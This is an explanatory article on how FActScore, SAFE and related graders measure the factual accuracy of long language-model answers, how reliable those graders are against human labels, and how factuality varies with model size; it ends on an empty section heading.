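# FActScore and SAFE: measuring the factual accuracy of long AI answers, and whether it improves with model size

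## How a long answer is scored claim by claim

FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) measure how much of a long answer from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is factually accurate. Both break the answer into short statements and check each one against a source, which is Wikipedia for FActScore and Google Search for SAFE. Researchers have used both to argue that larger models are more factual than smaller ones. "Long-form factuality in large language models", the paper that introduced SAFE, also argues that a language model can check facts as well as paid human annotators. The strength of both arguments depends partly on what the scores count.

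### From one verdict to many

A single verdict of right or wrong is enough for a short answer, but a biography is harder to score because it contains many claims. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 155 words and 35 separate pieces of information. Judging each sentence as right or wrong doesn't solve the problem, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supports with information that it does not.

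Earlier researchers had tried two ways to score text that is only partly accurate. Some added a label for partial support, but applying it depends heavily on the annotator's judgment. Others required every part of a text to be accurate, so a text that is two-thirds accurate scores zero, the same as one that is a tenth accurate. Min and colleagues instead evaluated each atomic fact (or claim), a short statement carrying one piece of information.

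One example in the FActScore paper is a sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances, which yields eight claims. Wikipedia supports four of the eight, including that Garcia appeared in a show called ASAP. It does not support two others, which say she appeared in two further programmes. The last two claims say only that those programmes are TV shows. Annotators marked these Irrelevant because they matter only if Garcia was in the programmes.

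### The FActScore formula

Take an answer y, the list A(y) of claims in it, and a knowledge source C. Write S(y) for the number of those claims that C supports. The answer's factual precision is

f(y) = S(y) / |A(y)|

and the FActScore of a model is the average of f(y) over the prompts that the model answers. Each answer counts equally in this average, so a ten-claim biography weighs as much as one with sixty. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator: the published human-labelled scores come out right only if they do, which means that padding lowers the score.

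The definition rests on three assumptions, and Min and colleagues found cases that strain them.

- Whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate. Yet Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, while its text credits an earlier metal detector to Alexander Graham Bell, so annotators could reasonably disagree on whether Fischer "is an inventor".
- All claims matter equally. A wrong birthplace costs the same as a wrong cause of death.
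- The source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia gives both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions behind the score hold fairly well there. They warn against using it where facts are nuanced or open to debate.

The average excludes prompts that a model declines to answer (abstentions). In the human-labelled data, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of prompts and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, declined 0.5%. A model can raise its score by declining hard prompts or by writing very little. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of facts per answer with the score. The official software, distributed through PyPI, reports both. It also offers a penalty for short answers, by default those with fewer than ten facts. *Multilingual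 Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that without this penalty, an answer consisting of one correct fact would score 100%.

### The automatic version

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic estimator. It uses language models to extract or check claims, called graders here to distinguish them from the model being tested.

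A program splits the biography into sentences and gives each one separately to InstructGPT, with instructions to break it into atomic facts. For each fact, a retrieval system picks five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page. The grader receives the passages, the fact and the words "True or False?". The program compares the grader's probabilities for "True" and "False" if they are available. Otherwise, as with ChatGPT, it looks for either word in the reply.

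One variant adds a second test and counts a claim as supported only if it passes both. The second test hides each token (a word or part of a word) of the claim in turn, uses a separate model to estimate how likely the hidden token is given the text in the knowledge source, and averages the estimates. The best variants put the three commercial systems in the same order as the human labels did, but they are less reliable on single claims.

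Extracting facts from isolated sentences can produce ambiguous claims. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty can yield the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", without identifying the film. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) consider this harmless in FActScore, where the grader checks every claim against one known page. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider it a fault, because a grader that cannot identify the film can misjudge the claim. The ambiguity is clearly a problem when the evidence comes from a search engine.

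### LongFact and SAFE

Researchers began using search engines to check claims when they moved beyond biographies. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which scores the answers. Some LongFact prompts are about objects and others are about concepts.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, followed the LongFact procedure to create their own prompts. They told a model to write general questions, each about one specific thing that is niche within its topic, such as a person, place, event or company. The questions were not supposed to single out an aspect such as the thing's history or significance. One prompt asks for some details about the Hague Conventions. Like Wei and colleagues, they also added a request for as many details and examples as possible. This made the answers long,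 and GPT-4-Turbo's averaged 109 claims.

The scored prompts are somewhat less varied than the number of topics, 38, suggests. Song and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues scored only answers to the object prompts, and that in six topics, including mathematics and medicine, most of these prompts ask who somebody is, which again calls for a biography.

SAFE scores an answer in five steps:

1. A grader extracts claims with FActScore's own prompt, plus a brief description of the task.
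2. The grader rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" becomes "*The Devil's Advocate* was directed by Taylor Hackford".
3. The grader drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. Wei and colleagues' illustration is an answer about the Eiffel Tower that mentions that the Nile is in Egypt.
4. The grader writes a Google query for each remaining claim, receives the results and writes another query, five times by default.
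5. The grader labels the claim Supported or Not Supported in the light of everything the searches returned.

For the last step, Huang and Chen, whose evaluator follows the same workflow, tell the grader that the evidence need not state the claim outright as long as it strongly implies it. Song and colleagues found that the relevance check also removes claims that bear on the question. Repeating the steps for each claim is slow. Zhao and colleagues measured about 28 minutes and $0.50 per answer for SAFE when its steps ran one after another, compared with 40 seconds and $0.02 for FActScore.

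SAFE covers open topics rather than one kind of prompt, and checks claims against the web rather than a single Wikipedia page. Unlike FActScore, it removes irrelevant claims before scoring, so digressions don't lower the score. Wei and colleagues also changed how the score is calculated.

### Adding recall: F1@K

Factual precision is easy to exploit. As Huang and Chen observe, a model could reach a very high score by stating only the one thing it is most confident about. Wei and colleagues therefore added a term for quantity. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FactCorrector*, set out the definitions compactly. With S supported claims out of |A|, and a target K that the evaluator chooses:

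P = S / |A|

R_K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

P is factual precision and R_K is factual recall at K. F1@K is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so an answer needs high precision and high recall to score well. Supported claims beyond the first K do not increase recall.

Suppose answer A has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and answer B has 10 claims, all supported. Precision alone favours B, by 1.00 to 0.75. Under F1@K the winner depends on the target:

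| K | A: recall | A: F1@K | B: recall | B: F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A scores much higher than B at K = 40, but B wins with a perfect score at K = 10. The order flips between K = 13 and K = 14. A high target favours long answers because, as long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (|A| + K). When K is large, the denominator is nearly the same for every answer, so the score depends mostly on the number of supported claims, and unsupported claims lower it only slightly.

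The method doesn't fix K, and researchers choose very different values. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they test, calculated separately for each set of prompts. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) follows the same rule and uses 55 for LongFact and 43 for biographies. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) also uses medians, but sets K at 20 for biographies. For LongFact, Huang and Chen used 100, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 64. Answer A would score 0.63 at K = 55, 0.58 at K = 64 and 0.43 at K = 100. When K is a median, a model's score also depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues found that a different pool of models can change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

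Published versions of the formula differ. Huang and Chen calculate recall by counting all claims towards K, including unsupported ones, which would raise answer A's score from 0.75 to 0.86 at K = 40.

"Recall" is also a loose name for R_K. Recall usually means the share of the things that should be present that actually are. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures it that way, by comparing an answer with a list of facts that a good answer should cover. R_K uses no such list. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Under F1@K, any other supported claims about Mary would count as much as the missing ones.

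With F1@K, at least as Song and colleagues apply it, a model can't avoid a low score by refusing to answer. They average over all prompts, so an answer with no supported claims counts as zero, whereas FActScore leaves refusals out of the average.

### Unsupported, false and hallucinated

A claim labeled "Not-supported" may still be true. In Min and colleagues' annotation, the label covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it has no evidence for. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty that says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim is correct, and the film's Wikipedia page confirms it, but FActScore counts it as an error because Flaherty's page does not.

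Web search narrows this gap but does not close it. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with Google results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 unsettled. A two-way label would call the last two groups, 144 claims in all, unsupported, but only about 6% of these had clear evidence against them. The unsupported share should therefore not be read as the share of false claims. The 135 unsettled claims are not necessarily true, either. Some were too vague to check, and for others no search result connected the parts of the claim. *FactBench* (2024) describes SAFE's negative label as "refuted", which is too strong. *DeepFact* (2026) gives the labels as supported, not supported and irrelevant.

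The gap may be modest for biographies. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about obscure people, for whom Wikipedia's coverage should be thinnest, and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. The sample is small, and it is weak evidence about open topics.

A grader can also mark a false claim as supported. According to Wikipedia's text, Sajid Nadiadwala won several awards for a debut director for the film *Kick*, but a table on the site correctly listed one. A grader that retrieved only the text would accept the claim of several awards.

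Some researchers distinguish hallucination from factual error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" only for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic hallucination) or with the text in the prompt (intrinsic hallucination). A factual error is a mismatch with the world as established sources record it. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games, this answer is wrong, but it isn't a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Now suppose a model is given a document that incorrectly places the 2024 games in Cape Town, and is asked where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true of the world but is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

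Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues object that two widely cited surveys include factual errors. By Bang and colleagues' definition, FActScore and SAFE measure factuality rather than hallucination, because neither compares an answer with what the model learned in training. The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. Training a model to decline when unsure prevents it from inventing facts but adds no knowledge, while correcting an outdated answer requires newer information.

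## Human judgement and the automatic graders

Much of the evidence on automatic graders relies on one set of human labels. Min and colleagues collected these labels in 2023 by paying people to check biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a commercial system that combines a language model with a search engine. They tested their estimator against the labels. Wei and colleagues later used the same biographies to argue that SAFE outperforms human annotators.

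### The 2023 human study

All 183 subjects have Wikipedia pages. Min and colleagues drew them evenly from 20 groups, one for each combination of five levels of prominence and four regions of the world, so obscure people count as much as famous ones. InstructGPT drafted a list of claims for each biography, and one group of annotators corrected it. A second group then used English Wikipedia to label each claim Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. These annotators were freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, had passed a two-hour test and earned $15 to $25 an hour.

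Two people labelled the same claims in a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable points, such as whether Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" after producing one music video. Another 21% were labelling mistakes. One involved the claim that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, which Wikipedia records on the England team's page.

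InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. PerplexityAI's score is surprisingly low, since it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims. Thirteen each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia, and seven were missing from pages that should have mentioned them if they were true. Five were subjective, often because PerplexityAI had copied someone's opinion, and three were annotators' errors. The last two were an irrelevant claim and one on which Wikipedia contradicted itself. PerplexityAI's citations didn't indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of supported sentences had one, as did 37.6% of unsupported sentences.

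All three systems did worse on less well-known people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most prominent group to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it uses search.

Accuracy was also lower in the later parts of a biography. Min and colleagues suggested two reasons: the facts that come first, such as nationality and profession, are more common in training data, and early errors may lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested the second idea on GPT-4o. They put errors into the first sentence of each biography, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate after a false opening and 90.8% after the original one. An error made the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong, but not the claims after that. Accuracy fell more when the model kept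 writing about one topic than when it covered several, so Zhao and colleagues concluded that accuracy falls mainly because the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably.

### How accurate is the FActScore estimator?

Min and colleagues say their automatic estimator has an error rate below 2%, meaning the gap between a system's estimated FActScore and its score from human labels. The table gives several estimates, with the error in percentage points in brackets. LLaMA is an open model from Meta, and NP is the test that hides each word of a claim in turn.

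| Grader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Random labels | 50.0 (7.5) | 50.0 (8.3) | 50.0 (21.5) |
| LLaMA with retrieval | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
| LLaMA with retrieval and NP | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |
| ChatGPT with retrieval and NP | 37.3 (5.2) | 53.6 (4.7) | 62.8 (8.7) |

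No single grader stays within two points of the human scores on all three systems. The claimed error of "under 2%" holds only with LLaMA with NP for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and a different grader for PerplexityAI. Choosing the right grader requires the human scores, which nobody has for a new model. Min and colleagues recommend running both LLaMA with NP and ChatGPT with retrieval, and reporting how well their scores correlate.

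For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, random labels give a score closer to the human score than LLaMA with retrieval does. This can happen because the error rate is based on an average, where opposite mistakes cancel. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported, and a grader wrongly rejects 15 of them and wrongly accepts 15 of the 40 unsupported ones. Its score is still 60%, so its error rate is zero even though 30 of its labels are wrong.

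Min and colleagues also measured how well each grader finds the individual claims that humans marked Not-supported. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that humans had also marked Not-supported with the share of unsupported claims that the grader caught. ChatGPT with retrieval scored 87.5 on InstructGPT's claims, 80.2 on ChatGPT's and 65.8 on PerplexityAI's. LLaMA with NP scored 83.2, 70.5 and 53.3. ChatGPT with retrieval is therefore better at identifying unsupported claims, even though LLaMA with NP estimates the average more accurately for two of the systems. Most of the mistakes ChatGPT with retrieval makes are accepting unsupported claims, so they don't cancel out in the average.

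An error that varies by system is worse for comparing models than a constant one. Human labels put PerplexityAI 13.2 points ahead of ChatGPT. LLaMA with NP ranks the two in the right order but puts the gap at only 2.9 points.

Newer graders have the same problem. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) tested four open models as graders against the 2023 labels. Google's Gemma, the best overall, overestimated InstructGPT's score by 6.3 points and ChatGPT's by 1.7, and underestimated PerplexityAI's by 4.2. Qwen was only 0.3 points off on InstructGPT but 18.9 off on PerplexityAI. All four ranked the three systems correctly. On ten more models, scores from a set-up using Gemma and another open model, Olmo, correlated above 0.99 with the original estimates but were consistently lower. GPT-4 scored 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% from the original graders.

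*LUQ* (2024) provides some evidence that the automatic FActScore tracks human judgement on individual answers. Three annotators checked 50 passages by a newer model, Yi-34B-Chat, and their scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the automatic ones. The correlation could be this high even if the automatic grader were always too generous or too harsh, so the result supports using it for ranking more than for absolute scores.

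### SAFE against the annotators

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human labels on about 16,000 claims. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the two agreed on 72% of them. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper than human checking. At $4 per biography for human checking, SAFE would cost about 20 cents. Zhao and colleagues measured a higher cost for SAFE, about 50 cents per answer, which is still an eighth of the human cost.

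The human labels used to test SAFE appear to be the 2023 FActScore labels. Song and colleagues criticise Wei and colleagues for evaluating SAFE only on FActScore's biographies. Min and colleagues' published averages also imply about 17,000 claims in that data, close to the number in SAFE's test. Annotators marked about 59% of those claims Supported, so a grader that accepted every claim would have agreed with them about 59% of the time. SAFE agreed with them 72% of the time, which is better, but not by a wide margin.

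SAFE and the annotators disagreed on 28% of claims, and SAFE was right in 76% of a sample of 100 disagreements. These figures suggest that SAFE was wrong on at least 7% or so of all claims (0.28 × 0.24), and the annotators on at least 21% or so (0.28 × 0.76). Both true error rates could be higher, because nobody checked whether SAFE and the annotators were both wrong on any of the 72% of claims where they agreed. The small sample also leaves a margin of about 8 points either way on the 76%, so SAFE's minimum error rate could be from 4% to 9%.

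A 21% error rate for the annotators is hard to reconcile with how often they agreed with each other. If two people choose between two labels and each independently mislabels 21% of claims, they will agree only about 67% of the time. The annotators actually agreed about 91% of the time, which is consistent with independent error rates of about 5% each. Most of their apparent mistakes must therefore have a common cause.

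The most likely cause is that annotators judged whether Wikipedia supported a claim, while SAFE judged whether Google results did. When a claim is true but absent from Wikipedia, "Not-supported" is the correct answer to the annotators' question, but it looks like an error to anyone who checks the web. The Irrelevant label could have a similar effect, because a web search will easily confirm that a programme is a TV show even if the subject of the biography never appeared in it.

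It is unclear how much of the 21% this explains. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 claims marked unsupported and found support for only three, which suggests a small effect. Huang and Chen replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure and found little change: the numbers of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's own at 0.93 and 0.82. But these numbers are totals, and longer answers tend to have more claims of both kinds whatever the source, which could raise the correlations.

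Zhao and colleagues avoided the mismatch by letting annotators use the whole internet. Three university students each checked 786 claims from 18 biographies, and the majority decided the label. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of claims and FActScore on 70.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's result mainly to its reliance on a single Wikipedia page. This is the fairer test of SAFE, but it is small and used biographies by different models, so the rise in SAFE's agreement from 72% to 84.5% can't be attributed to the change of question alone.

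Some of SAFE's errors come from the short extracts that Google returns. SAFE rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla has appeared in numerous plays, because the evidence is spread over several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page and no extract stated the claim. For the film *City of God*, all the searches that Zhao and colleagues show returned the same line, "75 wins & 50 nominations". SAFE counted these as 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected the correct number, four.

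### The "superhuman" dispute

Wei and colleagues wrote that language models "can achieve superhuman rating performance". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected on Twitter that "superhuman" seemed to mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker" rather than better than a true fact-checker, and compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. In the fuller text in ForkLog, he began "On a quick read" and admitted that he had not worked out much about the human subjects.

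Marcus's guess about the annotators was probably too harsh. If the labels came from Min and colleagues, the annotators were freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a test. SAFE was also right three times as often as the annotators in the sampled disagreements. Mistakes that both made would raise both error rates equally, so SAFE would still lead by about 15 points.

SAFE was compared with a weak form of human checking, though. In 90% of the data, only one person labelled each claim, and that person was supposed to rely on Wikipedia, whereas SAFE could run several Google searches per claim. Several people with the same access to the web might have done much better. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) makes a similar criticism of well-known language benchmarks, whose human scores often come from small samples and non-specialists. In a test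 of word meanings, for example, the annotators were not lexicographers and had no list of senses. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Wei and colleagues make: judged against the web, SAFE's labels for biographies were right more often than those of single annotators working from Wikipedia.

Comparing SAFE with experts, as Marcus's objection implies one should, is hard because experts are often wrong or disagree with one another. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the disputes were about how strictly to read a claim, such as whether "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure.

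*DeepFact* had PhD-level specialists check AI-written research reports in their own fields. The reports included 143 test claims with known answers, most of them altered to include an error. The specialists knew that some claims were tests, but not which ones. Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, which is very low, since rejecting every one would have scored 84%. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers, they reached 90.9%. The AI's reasoning sometimes misled them. When a specialist had been right and the AI was wrong, the specialist switched to the wrong answer in about one case in six.

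SAFE also did badly on these reports, so any advantage it has on biographies doesn't carry over to technical research. With GPT-4.1 as its grader, it was right on 55.9% of the 621 claims in the final test set, slightly below the 59% or so it would have scored by accepting every claim. It recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims, because it tends to reject a claim when its searches fail.

Several other graders are also less reliable when they reject a claim than when they accept one. The AI judge in Wilde and colleagues' study is one example. In an audit by Amatya and colleagues, people confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. ChatGPT's errors in the 2023 study were in the opposite direction, so researchers have to measure the direction of a grader's bias each time.

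### OpenAI's check of its own grader

AI companies now use similar graders to report on their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using a language model with web access to check for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. People independently judged the claims this grader extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. When staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which OpenAI took as grounds for trusting it.

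The argument is the same as the one for SAFE, but with less detail. OpenAI doesn't report the number of claims or the share of disagreements in which the grader was right, so we can't calculate a minimum error rate. The 75% agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims people judged correct. If they judged 90% correct, a grader that marked every claim correct would have agreed with them 90% of the time.

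Wilde and colleagues reported a similar review, in which senior fact-checkers examined more than 200 claims that the AI judge had rated false and the specialists had rated true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was either right or had found a real ambiguity, such as a statement that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. In the other 40%, the judge was wrong. If OpenAI's grader behaves similarly, it would find errors that people miss but still overstate the number of errors.

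OpenAI's 75% figure applies only to the grader for ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI graded answers to LongFact and FActScore prompts differently. Its o3 model listed the relevant claims in each answer, checked them in batches of ten with a web browser, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

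## Comparisons of models by size and generation

A language model's size usually means its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, so a 7B model has about seven billion. The argument that larger models are more factual goes back to the FActScore paper. Min and colleagues ran their automatic estimator on a wider set of models, including three sizes of the open model Alpaca. The 65B version scored higher than the 13B and 7B versions.

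Even then, size was clearly not the only influence. The 7B models in the same comparison scored from 17% to about 40%. Models of the same size can differ in their training text and in how their developers turned them into chatbots, and those differences account for the gap here.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues used SAFE to compare 13 models from four families (Gemini, GPT, Claude and PaLM-2) and found that larger models generally did better. But the companies behind these models had not published their sizes, so relative size has to be inferred from each company's product line. A company's best model may also have had better data and more careful training than its cheaper ones, and the comparison cannot separate those effects from the effect of size.

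Song and colleagues found the same tendency when they ran VeriScore on 16 models, with some exceptions. Qwen1.5-1.8B, for instance, scored higher than Mistral-7B v0.1, which has about four times as many parameters.

Answer length also complicates these comparisons, because VeriScore and SAFE both report F1@K, which rewards answers for containing more supported facts. If larger models tend to write more, some of their lead under F1@K comes from length rather than accuracy.

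### Open models of known size

Comparing open models within one family avoids some of these problems, because the sizes are public and the training is usually similar. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested 11 such models from three families. The models answered 64 prompts from FActScore, 401 from LongFact++ (an expanded version of LongFact) and 48 from WildHallucinations, which covers things people asked chatbots about in real conversations. Anthropic's Claude extracted the claims from every answer. It checked claims from the first two sets by web search and those from the third against WildHallucinations' own collection of web pages.

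The table gives the percentage of claims that Claude marked as supported. Claude searched the web rather than one Wikipedia page, so the first column is not a standard FActScore.

| Model | FActScore prompts | LongFact++ | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.7 | 37.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.4 | 51.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 59.3 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.5 | 65.0 | 35.8 |
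| Qwen3-14B | 67.2 | 68.7 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1 | 75.2 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.9 | 44.5 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6 | 53.4 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 61.2 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 43.2 | 58.7 | 28.4 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 57.8 | 73.0 | 39.9 |

This is the clearest evidence that larger models are more accurate. On LongFact++, support rises with every increase in size in all three families. On the other two sets, the only exception is Qwen3, where support doesn't rise from 14B to 32B. The fall on FActScore prompts is 2.1 points, which could easily be due to chance because each model produced only about 500 claims there.

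The larger Qwen3 models also gave more answers with no factual claims, which Chakrabarti treats as abstentions. The rate was 14.1% for the 14B model, 10.9% for the 32B model and 3.1% for the smallest. These abstentions can't explain the trend, because even if every one counted as zero, the 14B and 32B models would each score about 58% and the smallest about 8%.

Size predicts factual accuracy much less well across model families than within them. Llama-3.1-8B, with a quarter of the parameters of Qwen3-32B, scores 11 points higher on FActScore's biography prompts but 14 points lower on LongFact++. A ranking based only on biographies would therefore put the wrong model first for general topics.

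The percentages themselves are less reliable because nobody checked a sample of Claude's labels by hand and because the Qwen3 answers to FActScore prompts were short. Those answers averaged between 4.5 and 8.3 claims, whereas ChatGPT's biographies in the 2023 study averaged 35.

### Does reliability "scale inversely"?

Given these results, the paper's title is surprising, and so is the first sentence of its abstract, which says that bigger language models are less reliable. The claim is really about how the error rate changes within an answer. Chakrabarti fitted a statistical model that estimates the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer, p₀, and at the end, p₁. "Degradation" is the relative rise between them:

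D = (p₁ − p₀) / p₀

On FActScore prompts, D is 1.6% for Qwen3-0.6B and 229.6% for Qwen3-32B. But the starting error rate limits how large D can be. If a model starts at 97%, its D can't exceed 3.1%, even if every claim at the end is wrong, while a model that starts at 13.8% could reach 625%. The error rate at the end, which is the starting rate multiplied by 1 + D, matters more to a reader.

| Qwen3 model | Error at start | Relative rise (D) | Rise in points | Error at end |
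|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 1.6 | 98.6% |
| 1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 5.2 | 95.3% |
| 4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 25.7 | 92.2% |
| 8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 26.8 | 69.2% |
| 14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 20.1 | 35.9% |
| 32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 31.7 | 45.5% |

By the end of its answer, the 32B model has an error rate less than half that of the smallest model and close to the 8B model's rate at the start of its answer. On LongFact++, the same calculation gives a final error rate that falls with each increase in model size, from about 72% at 0.6B to 28% at 32B. The larger models are more reliable at both the start and the end of their answers, so the title is misleading if "reliability" means the chance that a given claim is correct.

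The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that errors may build up faster in larger models on some kinds of prompt. Chakrabarti also reports how fast the log-odds of an error rise through an answer, and this measure does not have the same ceiling. On LongFact++, the rise is steeper for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. This pattern is far from general. On FActScore prompts, the 4B model has the steepest slope in the Qwen3 family, and the larger OLMo model has a flatter slope than the smaller one.

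The paper's evidence that errors "snowball" is also a ratio and calls for the same caution. Among answers that mix supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3-0.6B followed an unsupported claim with another one 80% of the time, and a supported claim with an unsupported one 74% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 50% and 29%. The ratio of the two rates rose from 1.08 to 1.71, even though both rates fell. Errors could also cluster because a model knows one part of a topic better than another. When Zhao and colleagues planted errors in GPT-4o's biographies, the later text was no less accurate.

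Chakrabarti ran an experiment to test for cause and effect. While a model was writing, a larger model from the same family scored its candidate next words. Where the two disagreed strongly, the program reduced the probability of words where the disagreement was unusually far from its average, while keeping the average fixed. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. The result suggests that accuracy depends on how a model chooses words as it writes, as well as on what it has stored. But the larger model's probabilities also reflect what that model has stored, so I doubt the experiment separates the two causes cleanly.

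Checking only the opening of a large model's answer is a poor way to judge the rest, because accuracy declines as the answer goes on. In biographies written by Qwen3-32B, about 86% of claims at the start are supported, compared with about 54% at the end.

### Size and topic frequency

Larger models improve least in accuracy on subjects with little available information. On WildHallucinations, where half the subjects have no Wikipedia page, the best of the 11 models had only 42% of its claims supported. The human labels from 2023 also showed lower accuracy for obscure people.

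In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured the two influences together, using scholarly references instead of long answers. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow subjects with fewer than 50. An automatic system looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the record. Matching details raised the score, contradictions lowered it, and details the system could not confirm added nothing.

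For the main analysis they used 16 models with known sizes, from 1B to 405B, and fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, and serves as a proxy for how much the training data covers the topic. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve.

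Model size and topic frequency together explain about 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models, and 74% to 94% within single families. The weaker fit across families is consistent with differences in training between developers, though each family has only three to six models.

The formula implies that a larger model can partly make up for a rarer topic. Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.22 to the quality score in the Llama family, while a tenfold increase in the number of publications on a topic adds about 0.08. By that estimate, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as choosing a topic with several hundred times as many publications. The gains shrink towards both ends of the curve, where a model gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right.

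Smith and colleagues propose that a network stores more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts interfere with one another. The model can recall a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. Facts that appear often in training leave a stronger signal, and larger networks have less interference. They use this explanation to motivate the formula but do not derive the formula from it. Their data fit the explanation but do not rule out others.

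The numbers don't transfer directly to FActScore. Qwen3-8B scored 0.054 out of 1 on references, but in Chakrabarti's study, Claude found support for 47.5% of the model's claims on FActScore prompts. A reference needs an exact title and the right authors, while a biography includes easier claims such as a person's nationality. S is also an imperfect measure of frequency, because additional papers on a topic add new facts to remember as well as repeating old ones.

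### From one generation to the next

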